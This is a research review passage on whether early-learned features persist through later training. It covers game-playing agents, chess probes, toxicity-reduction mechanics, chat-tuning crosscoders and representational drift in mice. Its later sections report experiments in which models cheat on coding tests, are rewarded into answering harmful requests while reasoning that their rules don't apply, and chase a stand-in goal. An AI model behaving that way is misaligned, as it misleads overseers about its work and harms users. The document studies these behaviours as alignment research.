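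A sharp drop in the number of active features can also have a technical cause. In the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the number fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. The layer's activations had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the sparse autoencoder could no longer describe them well. Replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's version did more damage than replacing it with a constant average, and training the autoencoder for longer didn't bring the missing features back. The layer had changed, but we can't tell from the count how many of its old distinctions remained.

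The models are also small by current standards, and persistence seems to vary between them. In a study by He and colleagues, features of the readout followed mixed courses in the two smaller Pythia models. Nearly all persisted in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but most emerged late in OLMo-2, which is about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine how long features last.

### A baseline without reward

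None of these models was trained with reward, so every feature that lasted may have lasted because it kept helping to predict text. Lang gives the same explanation for why a diamond concept would survive. The studies therefore provide a baseline for how well features survive when a model is trained only on prediction. An early feature's survival in a rewarded agent is evidence about reward only if it exceeds that baseline.

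The baseline is probably higher for some features than for others. Shininess helps to predict how water, metal and polished wood will look, so prediction alone might preserve a general shine feature regardless of the agent's reward. A detector for the glint of the diamonds in one training room would be narrower, more like the "-ists" feature. If a model trained with reward kept using that detector while an otherwise identical model trained without reward lost it, the difference would be hard to explain by prediction.

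## Game-playing agents trained by reward

Most game-playing agents start from random weights and learn from scores or results rather than from predicting text, so reward shapes nearly every feature they act on.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then pushes the move probabilities towards the search's choices and the estimate towards the actual result. The search can find a good move that the network would rarely have chosen, and the network learns from it much as it would from a labelled example, rather than by policy gradient. Starvation should therefore be milder than in an agent that learns only from its own choices.

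### Chess concepts at every layer and checkpoint

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in copies of the network saved during a million training steps. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores things such as threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops.

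The researchers trained a new linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They used the same positions throughout, so changes in AlphaZero's style of play couldn't affect the results. A penalty limited each probe to a small share of a layer's 16,384 activations, so a concept spread thinly over many activations could look weaker than it was.

Many concepts became easier to decode starting around step 32,000. By step 64,000, a probe halfway through the 20 layers explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

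*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022, journal version) reports that some concepts became harder to decode later in training. Stockfish's score for threats matched AlphaZero's activations more closely at first, then less closely as the program grew stronger. After step 100,000, Stockfish's score for material, the total value of the pieces, also became harder to decode from the later layers. AlphaZero still represented the pieces, since a simple difference in piece counts became easier to decode with depth in the trained network, but it had probably come to value them differently from Stockfish. For threats, the later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

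### What happened to material

McGrath and colleagues used a separate regression to study AlphaZero's estimate of the result, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At each checkpoint they fitted

estimate ≈ tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₆*c*₆ + *b*),

where *c*₁ to *c*₆ are Stockfish's scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance, a score for certain combinations of pieces. The function tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. They divided each score by its standard deviation so that the weights could be compared.

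Over three AlphaZero training runs, material and space were the first concepts whose weights clearly differed from zero, at step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed after step 8,000, but their weights rose substantially only from about step 32,000. AlphaZero learned the importance of material mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000 and refined it afterwards. Mobility was also entering its estimates between those steps.

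So AlphaZero kept using material. After about 128,000 training steps, a second regression, on piece counts alone, gave the individual pieces values close to those chess players use. Early estimates depended mostly on material, so its share of the total weight must have fallen, but McGrath and colleagues give no figure showing whether its own weight fell too. The weight on imbalance rose a little around step 32,000 and soon returned to about zero, but it was too small to make imbalance a good example of a feature AlphaZero once relied on.

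When a player sacrifices pieces to attack the opponent's king, material conflicts with king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The version from step 16,000 valued material crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000, which evaluated it well. The step-32,000 version underestimated the attacks that the step-64,000 version launched by sacrificing material. The version from step 128,000 sometimes accepted these sacrifices, defended well and won with its extra pieces. Material evidently still influenced how the later versions played, but other considerations could outweigh it.

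In the regression formula, a sacrifice can increase the sum even if the weight on material stays the same. Suppose material has a weight of 1 and king safety a weight of 0.5. Giving up one standard deviation of material to gain 2.5 standard deviations of king safety changes the sum by −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, so the sacrifice looks slightly favourable.

The regression shows an association, but it doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. An outside program calculated the concepts from the board, and nobody removed anything from the network. When two concepts are correlated, a small change in the network can also shift a lot of regression weight from one to the other. Intervening is difficult in chess because changing one concept often changes others. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety might expose the king to check.

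Material and king safety also each carry information that the other lacks, so neither can replace the other the way crystal structure can replace shine. AlphaZero's progress from a crude valuation of the pieces to an accurate one is a closer parallel, but the regression can't show whether the network adjusted its early valuation or built a new one.

### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so moving right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When they later put coins elsewhere, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right instead of going to the coin.

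The coin still influenced the agent's moves a little, because the agent missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. But the coin had no discernible effect on the critic, whose estimates of future reward were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic's estimates were highest.

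The two-feature model would explain why only the actor responded to the coin if the agent learned the coin feature second. Squared error gives a redundant later feature no learning signal, while policy gradient still gives it some. The experiment didn't establish which feature the agent learned first.

### Does varied training remove the stand-in?

Langosco and colleagues trained other agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to ignore it, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from its own version of the experiment, where spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

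The stand-in was harder to avoid in mazes, where the agent's goal was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner and trained a separate agent for each region size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used the corner as a stand-in for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

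*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined 15 of these agents at points where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The agents with training regions one or two squares wide didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area. Those with training regions 3 to 15 squares wide did, but all 13 were less likely to choose the cheese the further it was from the corner. This effect did not clearly weaken as the training region grew, even though a region 15 squares wide covers 36% of a full-sized maze.

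This isn't conclusive evidence that all 13 agents still followed the corner. An agent that had only seen cheese near the corner might also be worse at recognising it elsewhere. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of these regression coefficients are unreliable, although their signs were consistent.

A more important limitation is that every agent started from random weights and trained with a single arrangement throughout. The results show that variety can prevent an agent from coming to rely on a stand-in, but not that it can end that reliance once it has formed. In the two-feature model under policy gradient, when the stand-in fails in 2% of cases, an agent that has both features from the start gets nine in ten of those cases right after about 330 units of training time. If the agent's weight on the stand-in has already reached 6 when the better feature becomes available, it needs about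 10,400 units to get even half of them right.

These experiments also don't show what longer training would do. Langosco and colleagues generally trained their agents for 200 million steps and didn't test whether the stand-in weakened with more. If the coin is always at the end of the level, relying on the stand-in causes no mistakes for extra training to correct. Their agents received an entropy bonus, but its coefficient was 0.01, which is too small in the two-feature model to keep an early weight from growing large.

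### Cheese and corner in the same network

Mini and colleagues also examined the internals of the agent trained with a region five squares wide. The agent behaved much as Turner's theory of shards would suggest, with different goals in different situations. Turner proposed and supervised the study. In about 5,000 mazes that made the agent choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice correctly in 82% of mazes. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that considers only the length of its route. Seeing cheese nearby seems to have made the agent more likely to approach it.

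About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. A channel is a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

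The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. This often sent it towards the matching part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. They couldn't send it everywhere, and steering it was harder far from its usual route to the top-right corner. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than edits to all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

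In another test, the researchers recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent any less likely to go there. The evidence that the agent used an internal cheese feature is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular corner feature, although its behaviour shows that the corner attracted it.

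Both features were useful in training, which may be why both remained. Heading for the corner brought the agent close to the cheese, and tracking the cheese led it to the exact square. But Mini and colleagues studied only the finished network, so their results can't show which feature came first or whether the corner once influenced the agent more.

### Early experience and resetting layers

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that overtraining on early experience can do lasting damage. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them for 100,000 updates before normal training resumed. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

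The proposed remedy resets some of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the agent's stored experience. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores for three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, playing Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, controlling simulated bodies | All | 501 | 656 |
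| DrQ, controlling simulated bodies from images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the agents made many updates for each new piece of experience. Weight penalties and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't solve the problem the way resets did. Performance suffered badly if the researchers also erased the stored experience at each reset. An agent could therefore recover while still learning partly from its earliest data.

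Resetting only the last layer worked best for the Atari agent. This suggests that the earlier layers already held features that could support better play, and that the last layer was preventing the agent from using them. Image classifiers similarly improved when researchers retrained only their last layer. In the two-feature model, a reset would return the weights on shine and crystal structure to about zero, and the agent's confidence would no longer suppress updates to the better feature.

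However, the scores don't show that this is what happened. Nobody identified an early feature in these agents or checked whether the reset readout stopped using it. The resets may instead have restored plasticity or corrected unstable value estimates. In one example, an agent's estimates had grown far too large, and a reset gave it a chance to learn reasonable ones.

### Features inherited from earlier training

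Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that networks tend to reuse features they already have, even when training could produce better ones. They called the reused features legacy features. Agents might be especially prone to this because the situations they encounter change as their play improves.

The researchers tested the idea under controlled conditions using image classifiers. Each network trained for 700 epochs on altered data, such as a small part of the dataset or images with many wrong labels, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. Between the two stages, they fitted a new last layer to measure how useful the early features were for the final task.

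Early features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, but those that supported about 60% left the finished network noticeably worse at classifying new pictures. The networks apparently replaced nearly useless features but kept fairly good ones. Neurons losing their ability to learn is unlikely to be the main explanation, since that should also have harmed the networks that started with nearly useless features.

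Shine would be a fairly good early feature in this sense, so these results are some of the best evidence that it could last. The networks with fairly good early features also ended up using more directions in their activations, as one would expect if they were combining several imperfect features. But Igl and colleagues didn't follow any individual feature from the first stage to the second. Their classifiers also learned from labels rather than reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether training by reward would preserve such features more strongly.

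One method periodically trains a new network to imitate the current agent's actions and value estimates, then continues training with the new network. The new network could therefore copy the agent's behaviour without inheriting its features. On six games from ProcGen, the collection that includes CoinRun, this method improved average scores on levels the agents had never seen. In one game, Climber, scores improved on the unseen levels but not on the training levels, which shows that agents that play equally well in training can perform differently on new levels.

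Imitation can improve a network even when its training data never changed, so this improvement doesn't prove that legacy features were the cause. The Atari resets suggested a problem in the readout, whereas Igl and colleagues blame the features below it. An agent could have both problems, since the resets raised scores on the tasks the agents were learning and imitation raised scores on new levels.

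### Following features through reward training

None of the studies found from 2025 and 2026 tests whether a better feature replaces one that a game-playing agent already uses. The two-stage maze experiment by Brown and Young comes close, but it tested only preferences between equally good features.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked an agent's internal concepts during training. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained new probes every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, looking for two concepts that describe how the agent will act on each square of the board. Both largely appeared early, and the agent's representations of them improved slightly over the rest of training. This shows that concepts related to planning can remain decodable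 as training on reward continues, but neither concept had a more accurate alternative that could have replaced it.

Other recent studies address different questions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches the chess program for concepts that people lack. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies features that became more common as language-model agents trained, including a group related to Napoleon, but doesn't test whether they displaced earlier ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that the most important features of language models trained by reward changed rank much more between checkpoints than those of a model trained on examples, which suggests some turnover.

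The tools for a direct test already exist. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze with an adjustable probability, *α*, that the cheese appears in a random place instead of the corner. Researchers could train an agent with *α* at zero until it relied on the corner, then raise *α* and continue training. At each checkpoint, they could measure how well a probe decodes the distance to the corner, how much removing that information changes the agent's route, and how often the agent chooses the cheese. Repeating the experiment but raising *α* earlier or later would show whether more reward for going to the corner makes the agent's reliance on it harder to replace.

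## Language models trained further with reward

Developers train language models in a different order from most game-playing agents. A model first learns to predict a very large amount of text, then usually learns from examples of good answers, and only then receives rewards. By that point it may already have features for both shine and crystal structure. Training with reward could still build new features, or it could mainly change how much the existing ones influence what the model writes. In the second case, many of the features could remain because they help the model predict text, and the effect of reward that might persist is how much each feature influences the output.

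### Features that training bypassed

A model can stop acting on a feature while keeping nearly all the machinery behind it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, showed this in GPT2-medium, a small language model that often continues rude prompts with insults and swearing. Each of its 24 layers has a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two sets of weights. The key *k* determines which activations *x* switch the neuron on, and the value *v* is what the neuron then adds to the model's running state. The block's output is

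Σᵢ σ(*x* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*,

where σ is close to zero for clearly negative inputs.

The researchers trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. On 1,199 provocative prompts, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

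The toxic neurons' weights had barely changed, and weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that switches the toxic neurons on. When the researchers multiplied the keys of seven of the roughly 98,000 neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value.

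In the shine example, this would be as if the readout weight *a* stayed at 1 instead of falling to zero, while earlier layers learned to keep *s* low whenever shine would lead to the wrong action. Because *a* would be unchanged, anything that raised *s* would let shine influence the action again.

Lee and colleagues measured the internal features directly, which few studies of this kind do. However, the model had learned the toxic features through prediction, and they had never been rewarded. DPO also trains the model on a fixed set of pairs instead of rewarding its own attempts, and no better feature replaced the toxic ones. So the experiment shows how training can bypass a feature, but not whether a rewarded feature would persist after the model learned a better one.

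### Features that only look new

Chat training teaches models to do things that prediction alone doesn't, such as refusing a dangerous request, so it might have to build new features as well as redirect existing ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for new features by fitting a crosscoder to the activations of a middle layer in the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. An entry whose direction had almost no length in the base model should represent something that chat training had added. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 such entries, but most were not specific to the chat model.

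One cause was the crosscoder's penalty, which pushes weak features towards zero. Suppose, as a simplification, that it subtracts 0.3 from every strength. A feature with a strength of 0.25 in the base model and 1 in the chat model would then be recorded as 0 and 0.7. It would seem to have appeared during chat training, although training had only made it four times stronger. Another cause is that the crosscoder can represent the same concept with a single entry in the chat model and a combination of other entries in the base model.

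To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new entry could explain the base model's activations. If *f*(*x*) is the entry's strength on input *x*, *d* is its direction in the chat model and *h*(*x*) is a model's actual activation, they found the number *β* that minimises

Σ ‖*β f*(*x*) *d* − *h*(*x*)‖².

They calculated *β* for both models and divided the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the developers' informal account, adds that most of the supposedly new entries looked like noise on inspection.

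A crosscoder that limits how many entries can be active, instead of penalising their length, largely avoided both errors. Its chat-specific entries were easier to interpret. Some responded to harmful requests, some to false statements by the user, and one to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. About 40% of them were mostly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Ordinary text rarely contains such markers, so these entries are good candidates for features that chat training built.

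The researchers also tested whether the entries affected behaviour. They added chat-specific entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output with the real chat model's. Over the first few words of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the entries closed 50% of the gap between the two outputs, while adding the other half closed 6%. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not capture mattered at least as much as the part it did.

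So chat training seems to change some features a great deal, but the study doesn't show whether it created them. Minder and colleagues point out that their method doesn't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different inputs. They also compared the model only before and after chat training, so they can't separate the effect of reward from that of the examples the model learned from first. They saw the same crosscoder errors in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, so counts of new features in such models need the same check.

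### How many weights reward changes

If reward mostly adjusts existing features, it might need to change only a few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training on examples. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no supervised stage before it, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

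The changed weights were spread over nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs but allowed only those weights to change, the new models performed as well as the originals or better. Every weight also ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original model, though this would be likely anyway if the weights hardly moved during training. Runs that differed only in their random seed changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

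*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes the unchanged weights to rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In this format, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding erases any update smaller than half of that. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and no longer had large numbers of unchanged weights.

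Rounding might also explain part of the overlap between runs. The gaps between the values a weight can be rounded to are smaller for smaller weights, about an eighth as large near 0.002 as near 0.02. A small update is therefore more likely to change a small weight, and runs that start from the same model start with the same small weights.

Rounding affects both reward training and ordinary supervised training, so the finding still shows that reward makes smaller changes. Mukherjee and colleagues traced this mainly to the data. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. They also found that removing a penalty for departing from the original model made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%. Lee and colleagues had suspected that such a penalty caused the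 small changes in their own model.

Neither study of weights identifies features. GPT2-medium's toxicity fell by more than half though its weights barely changed, so a small change in weights is weak evidence that a model still uses the same features.

### Why training on a model's own answers preserves more

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using dozens of settings and no penalty for departing from the original model. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their ability on other tasks.

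The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on the new task. In a small image task where they could train networks to completion, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total change in activations accounted for only 52% to 55%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. The type of training affected forgetting only through this divergence. Supervised training on answers chosen to minimize the divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

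Reward keeps the divergence small because the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training keeps only the successes, 75% of them use A and 25% use B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest distribution to the original among those that always succeed. Its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92, compared with ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for a model that learned only method B from someone else's examples.

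They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient ends at the nearest successful policy. Their proof treats training as repeated filtering and refitting, which would preserve the three-to-one ratio between A and B. If each method instead has its own score and policy gradient adjusts the scores directly, the more common method, A, gains faster. Solving the equations for this example shows that A accounts for 96% of the model's successes by the time it succeeds 99% of the time.

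Reward would then entrench whichever of two equally good methods the model already preferred. A model that tended to identify diamonds by shine when first rewarded would end up doing so almost exclusively, even if it also knew about crystal structure. More pretraining could reverse the outcome by making the model prefer crystal structure. This resembles the path dependence in Turner's prediction, except that here pretraining sets the initial preference and reward only strengthens it.

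The evidence here is mostly behavioural. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved in total, but not what they represented. If a model switched from using shine to using crystal structure without changing its answers, the KL divergence would stay at zero. The experiments also show that training with reward preserves abilities unrelated to the new task, whereas a better feature competes with the old one for the same task.

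### Opinions across training stages

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested whether the opinions a language model learns in one stage of training survive the next. They put 550 questions on 11 controversial topics, such as immigration and abortion, to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, another language model judged whether the answers were in favor, opposed or neutral.

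During supervised training on real conversations with a chatbot, one model's rate of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and reached roughly its final level in the first 9% of that training. When the same model learned from artificial instructions instead, its answers became more supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular collections of human and machine preferences. They report little further change in the models' views, though the size of the change varied by topic. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 percentage points under PPO, a policy-gradient method, and by 27 points under a relative of DPO. But in most of these data, the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same opinions, so training on them would do little to change the models' views.

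For a stronger test, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO now had a large effect, raising support for immigration by 53 percentage points in a model that already leaned that way. When the preferred answers went against the model's existing opinion, DPO moved it only partway toward them. PPO changed support by at most 2 points in either case.

PPO includes an explicit penalty for departing from the earlier model, and when Bhatia and colleagues weakened it, opinions changed more. The opinions lasted at least partly because of this penalty, so their persistence is weak evidence of what credit assignment would do without it. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether a model whose answers changed had lost the features behind its earlier opinion.

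The influence of pretraining can also last through later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI systems in models' pretraining data, then gave all the models the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, including many examples about safety. Models pretrained on more positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baselines afterwards. Again, the researchers tested behaviour and not features, and the early influence came from training on prediction.

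### When a later reward opposes an earlier one

A more direct test first rewards a model for a habit and then rewards it for breaking that habit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They taught it a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They trained it on invented documents about the rules and on example answers, then rewarded it for following the constitution.

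In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests worded as mathematics problems. The original model, which had never learned the constitution, went from answering 8% of these requests harmfully to 82% in 60 training steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60% in that time, but by step 120 they answered harmfully about as often as the original. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, to 65% at step 120.

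The earlier training therefore delayed the new habit but didn't prevent it. The delay may have had little to do with the rule against harm, which the new reward opposed, because a model that had learned a constitution without that rule took about as long to pick up the habit.

Habits that the new reward didn't directly oppose persisted better, though not always. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models in coding tasks where cheating could earn a high score. The models with a constitution learned to cheat on similar coding tasks but still cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on a test of honesty. But the preference for America often weakened, even though neither reward targeted it.

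Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued in their written reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. So the rules still affected the models' reasoning, although they no longer stopped the harmful answers. This looks like a feature that stays decodable after it stops controlling the action. But the reasoning is part of the output, and without a probe or an ablation we can't say what the models represented internally.

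Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found more resistance to harmful training in an OpenAI model. They replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement-learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. On 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, the resulting model scored better than one given the same amount of standard training. When they then trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, its alignment scores fell less than a baseline model's and stayed higher.

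That is evidence that a rewarded trait can outlast some opposing training, but Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work is needed to explain why. The two studies differ in the model, the traits and the later training, so they don't show what makes a trait last. The earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues review also have conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for general skills. Baines and colleagues reported in 2026 that a small share of conflicting examples could erase the effects of some earlier alignment training.

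Learning a better feature would put less pressure on the old one than the later training in these experiments put on earlier habits, because both features support the same rewarded behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that a model can lose a habit within about a hundred steps when the opposite behaviour is rewarded. They don't show how long the habit would last if it had no effect on reward.

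### Right answers with suspect reasoning

If credit assignment strengthens whatever was active before a reward, it could also strengthen a habit that did not help earn the reward. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tested a version of this idea, which Turner had suggested. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with visible test cases. One test case in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

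The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They discarded those answers, checked the rest partly by hand, and trained the model on 146 honest solutions and the reasoning that had led to them, without the instruction to cheat. Afterwards, the model cheated more often on problems of the same kind than it had originally. When the researchers trained it on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it cheated less often.

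The likely reason is that the model learned to think about the test cases unprompted. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, but training left out the instruction that would have explained this focus. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in two GPT-4.1 models that already hacked often. In all three models, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it in.

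Turner took the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations that precede it. In the shine example, an agent might notice shine, think about it, and then choose correctly by crystal structure. The reward would still partly reinforce its habit of attending to shine.

But the experiment doesn't show this for reward or for internal features. The training was supervised, and the model was trained to reproduce every word of the reasoning. A commenter distinguished between reinforcing the reasoning that the model writes down and reinforcing the internal computation that produced the answer. Training on the text reinforces the written reasoning almost directly, but it is less certain to reinforce the original computation, because a different computation could make the same words more likely. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would help to separate the two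 effects, but the researchers hadn't done this. They measured how often the model hacked but didn't measure which features made it do so.

Another commenter asked whether the hacking would survive ordinary reinforcement learning that always filtered out hacks. Training the model this way for a long time would be a good test of whether a habit from flawed training persists despite better rewards. If the model stopped hacking, researchers could give it the original instruction again to see whether the habit returned unusually fast. The experiment didn't include this test.

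### New pretraining after reward

The most direct test of this question would take a language model already trained with reward, give it a large amount of new pretraining, and check which features drive the rewarded behaviour afterwards. No study found so far does this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on prediction comes before the later stages, while Khursheed and colleagues train on one reward and then another. Jagadeesh and colleagues come closest because they train a model on new data after rewarding it, but they chose that data to do harm and examined only behaviour.

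Such an experiment would need a pair of features like shine and crystal structure. Researchers might reward a small model for flagging unreliable news reports while it can recognise them only by crude signs, such as exclamation marks. They would first use ablations to confirm that the model relied on those signs. Further pretraining could then teach the model facts that let it judge the reports by their content, while the crude signs remained useful for predicting text.

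Comparing three copies of the model would help separate the possible causes of persistence. The first would go through the new pretraining with no further reward, the second would still occasionally be rewarded for flagging reports, and the third, as a baseline, would never have been rewarded. If the crude signs kept their influence only in the second copy, the continuing reward would be the likely cause. If they also kept it in the first, the effect of the early reward would have lasted without further reward.

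Testing the model on reports with calm punctuation and false content would show whether it had learned to judge content. The seven neurons Lee and colleagues described are a reason to look inside the model as well, because the weights behind the toxic behaviour remained after training had made that behaviour much rarer.

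## Changing neural codes and surviving intuitions in animals and people

In GPT2-medium, the behaviour changed while the weights behind it stayed almost the same. Recordings from trained mice show nearly the reverse. A mouse can behave the same way for weeks while the set of neurons carrying the necessary information changes. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

### Different neurons, same behaviour

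In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in the parietal cortex of five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. White walls at the start meant a left turn would earn a reward, and black walls meant a right turn would. The rest of the corridor looked the same either way. The mice had already mastered the task and performed almost perfectly throughout. They seemed to need the parietal cortex for it, because suppressing activity there in other mice cut accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after those mice had learned the task.

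On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished white trials from black ones. Only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Driscoll and colleagues also modelled how each neuron's activity depended on the mouse's position, running and other behaviour. This relationship stayed consistent over 10 to 20 days in only about 7% of neurons. The mice's behaviour varied too little from day to day to explain the change.

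Yet when the researchers each day trained a new decoder, which works like a probe, it could tell the two kinds of trial apart about equally well every time. So the distinction persisted even though most of the neurons encoding it changed. Language models similarly keep features whose directions rotate.

Drift can go further than this. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) recorded 379 neurons in the piriform cortex of six mice over 32 days. Many researchers had thought this region identifies smells. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded stably to the test odours for the whole period. Using the early part of each response, a decoder trained on the first day identified 74% of odours that day but 33% on the last day. Guessing would have scored 25%. The similarities between the responses to different odours also changed, so rotating the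 old code wouldn't have produced the new one.

### How behaviour can stay constant

Suppose a readout gives each neuron a fixed weight, and let **w** be the list of weights and **r** the list of the neurons' activities. If the activities change by Δ**r**, the output changes by

Δoutput = **w** · Δ**r**,

which is zero whenever the change is at right angles to **w**. With two neurons and weights of 1 and 1, the activities could drift from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the output would still be 1. Nothing has to steer the drift for this to help. Among 1,000 neurons, a change in a random direction has on average only a thousandth of its squared length along **w**.

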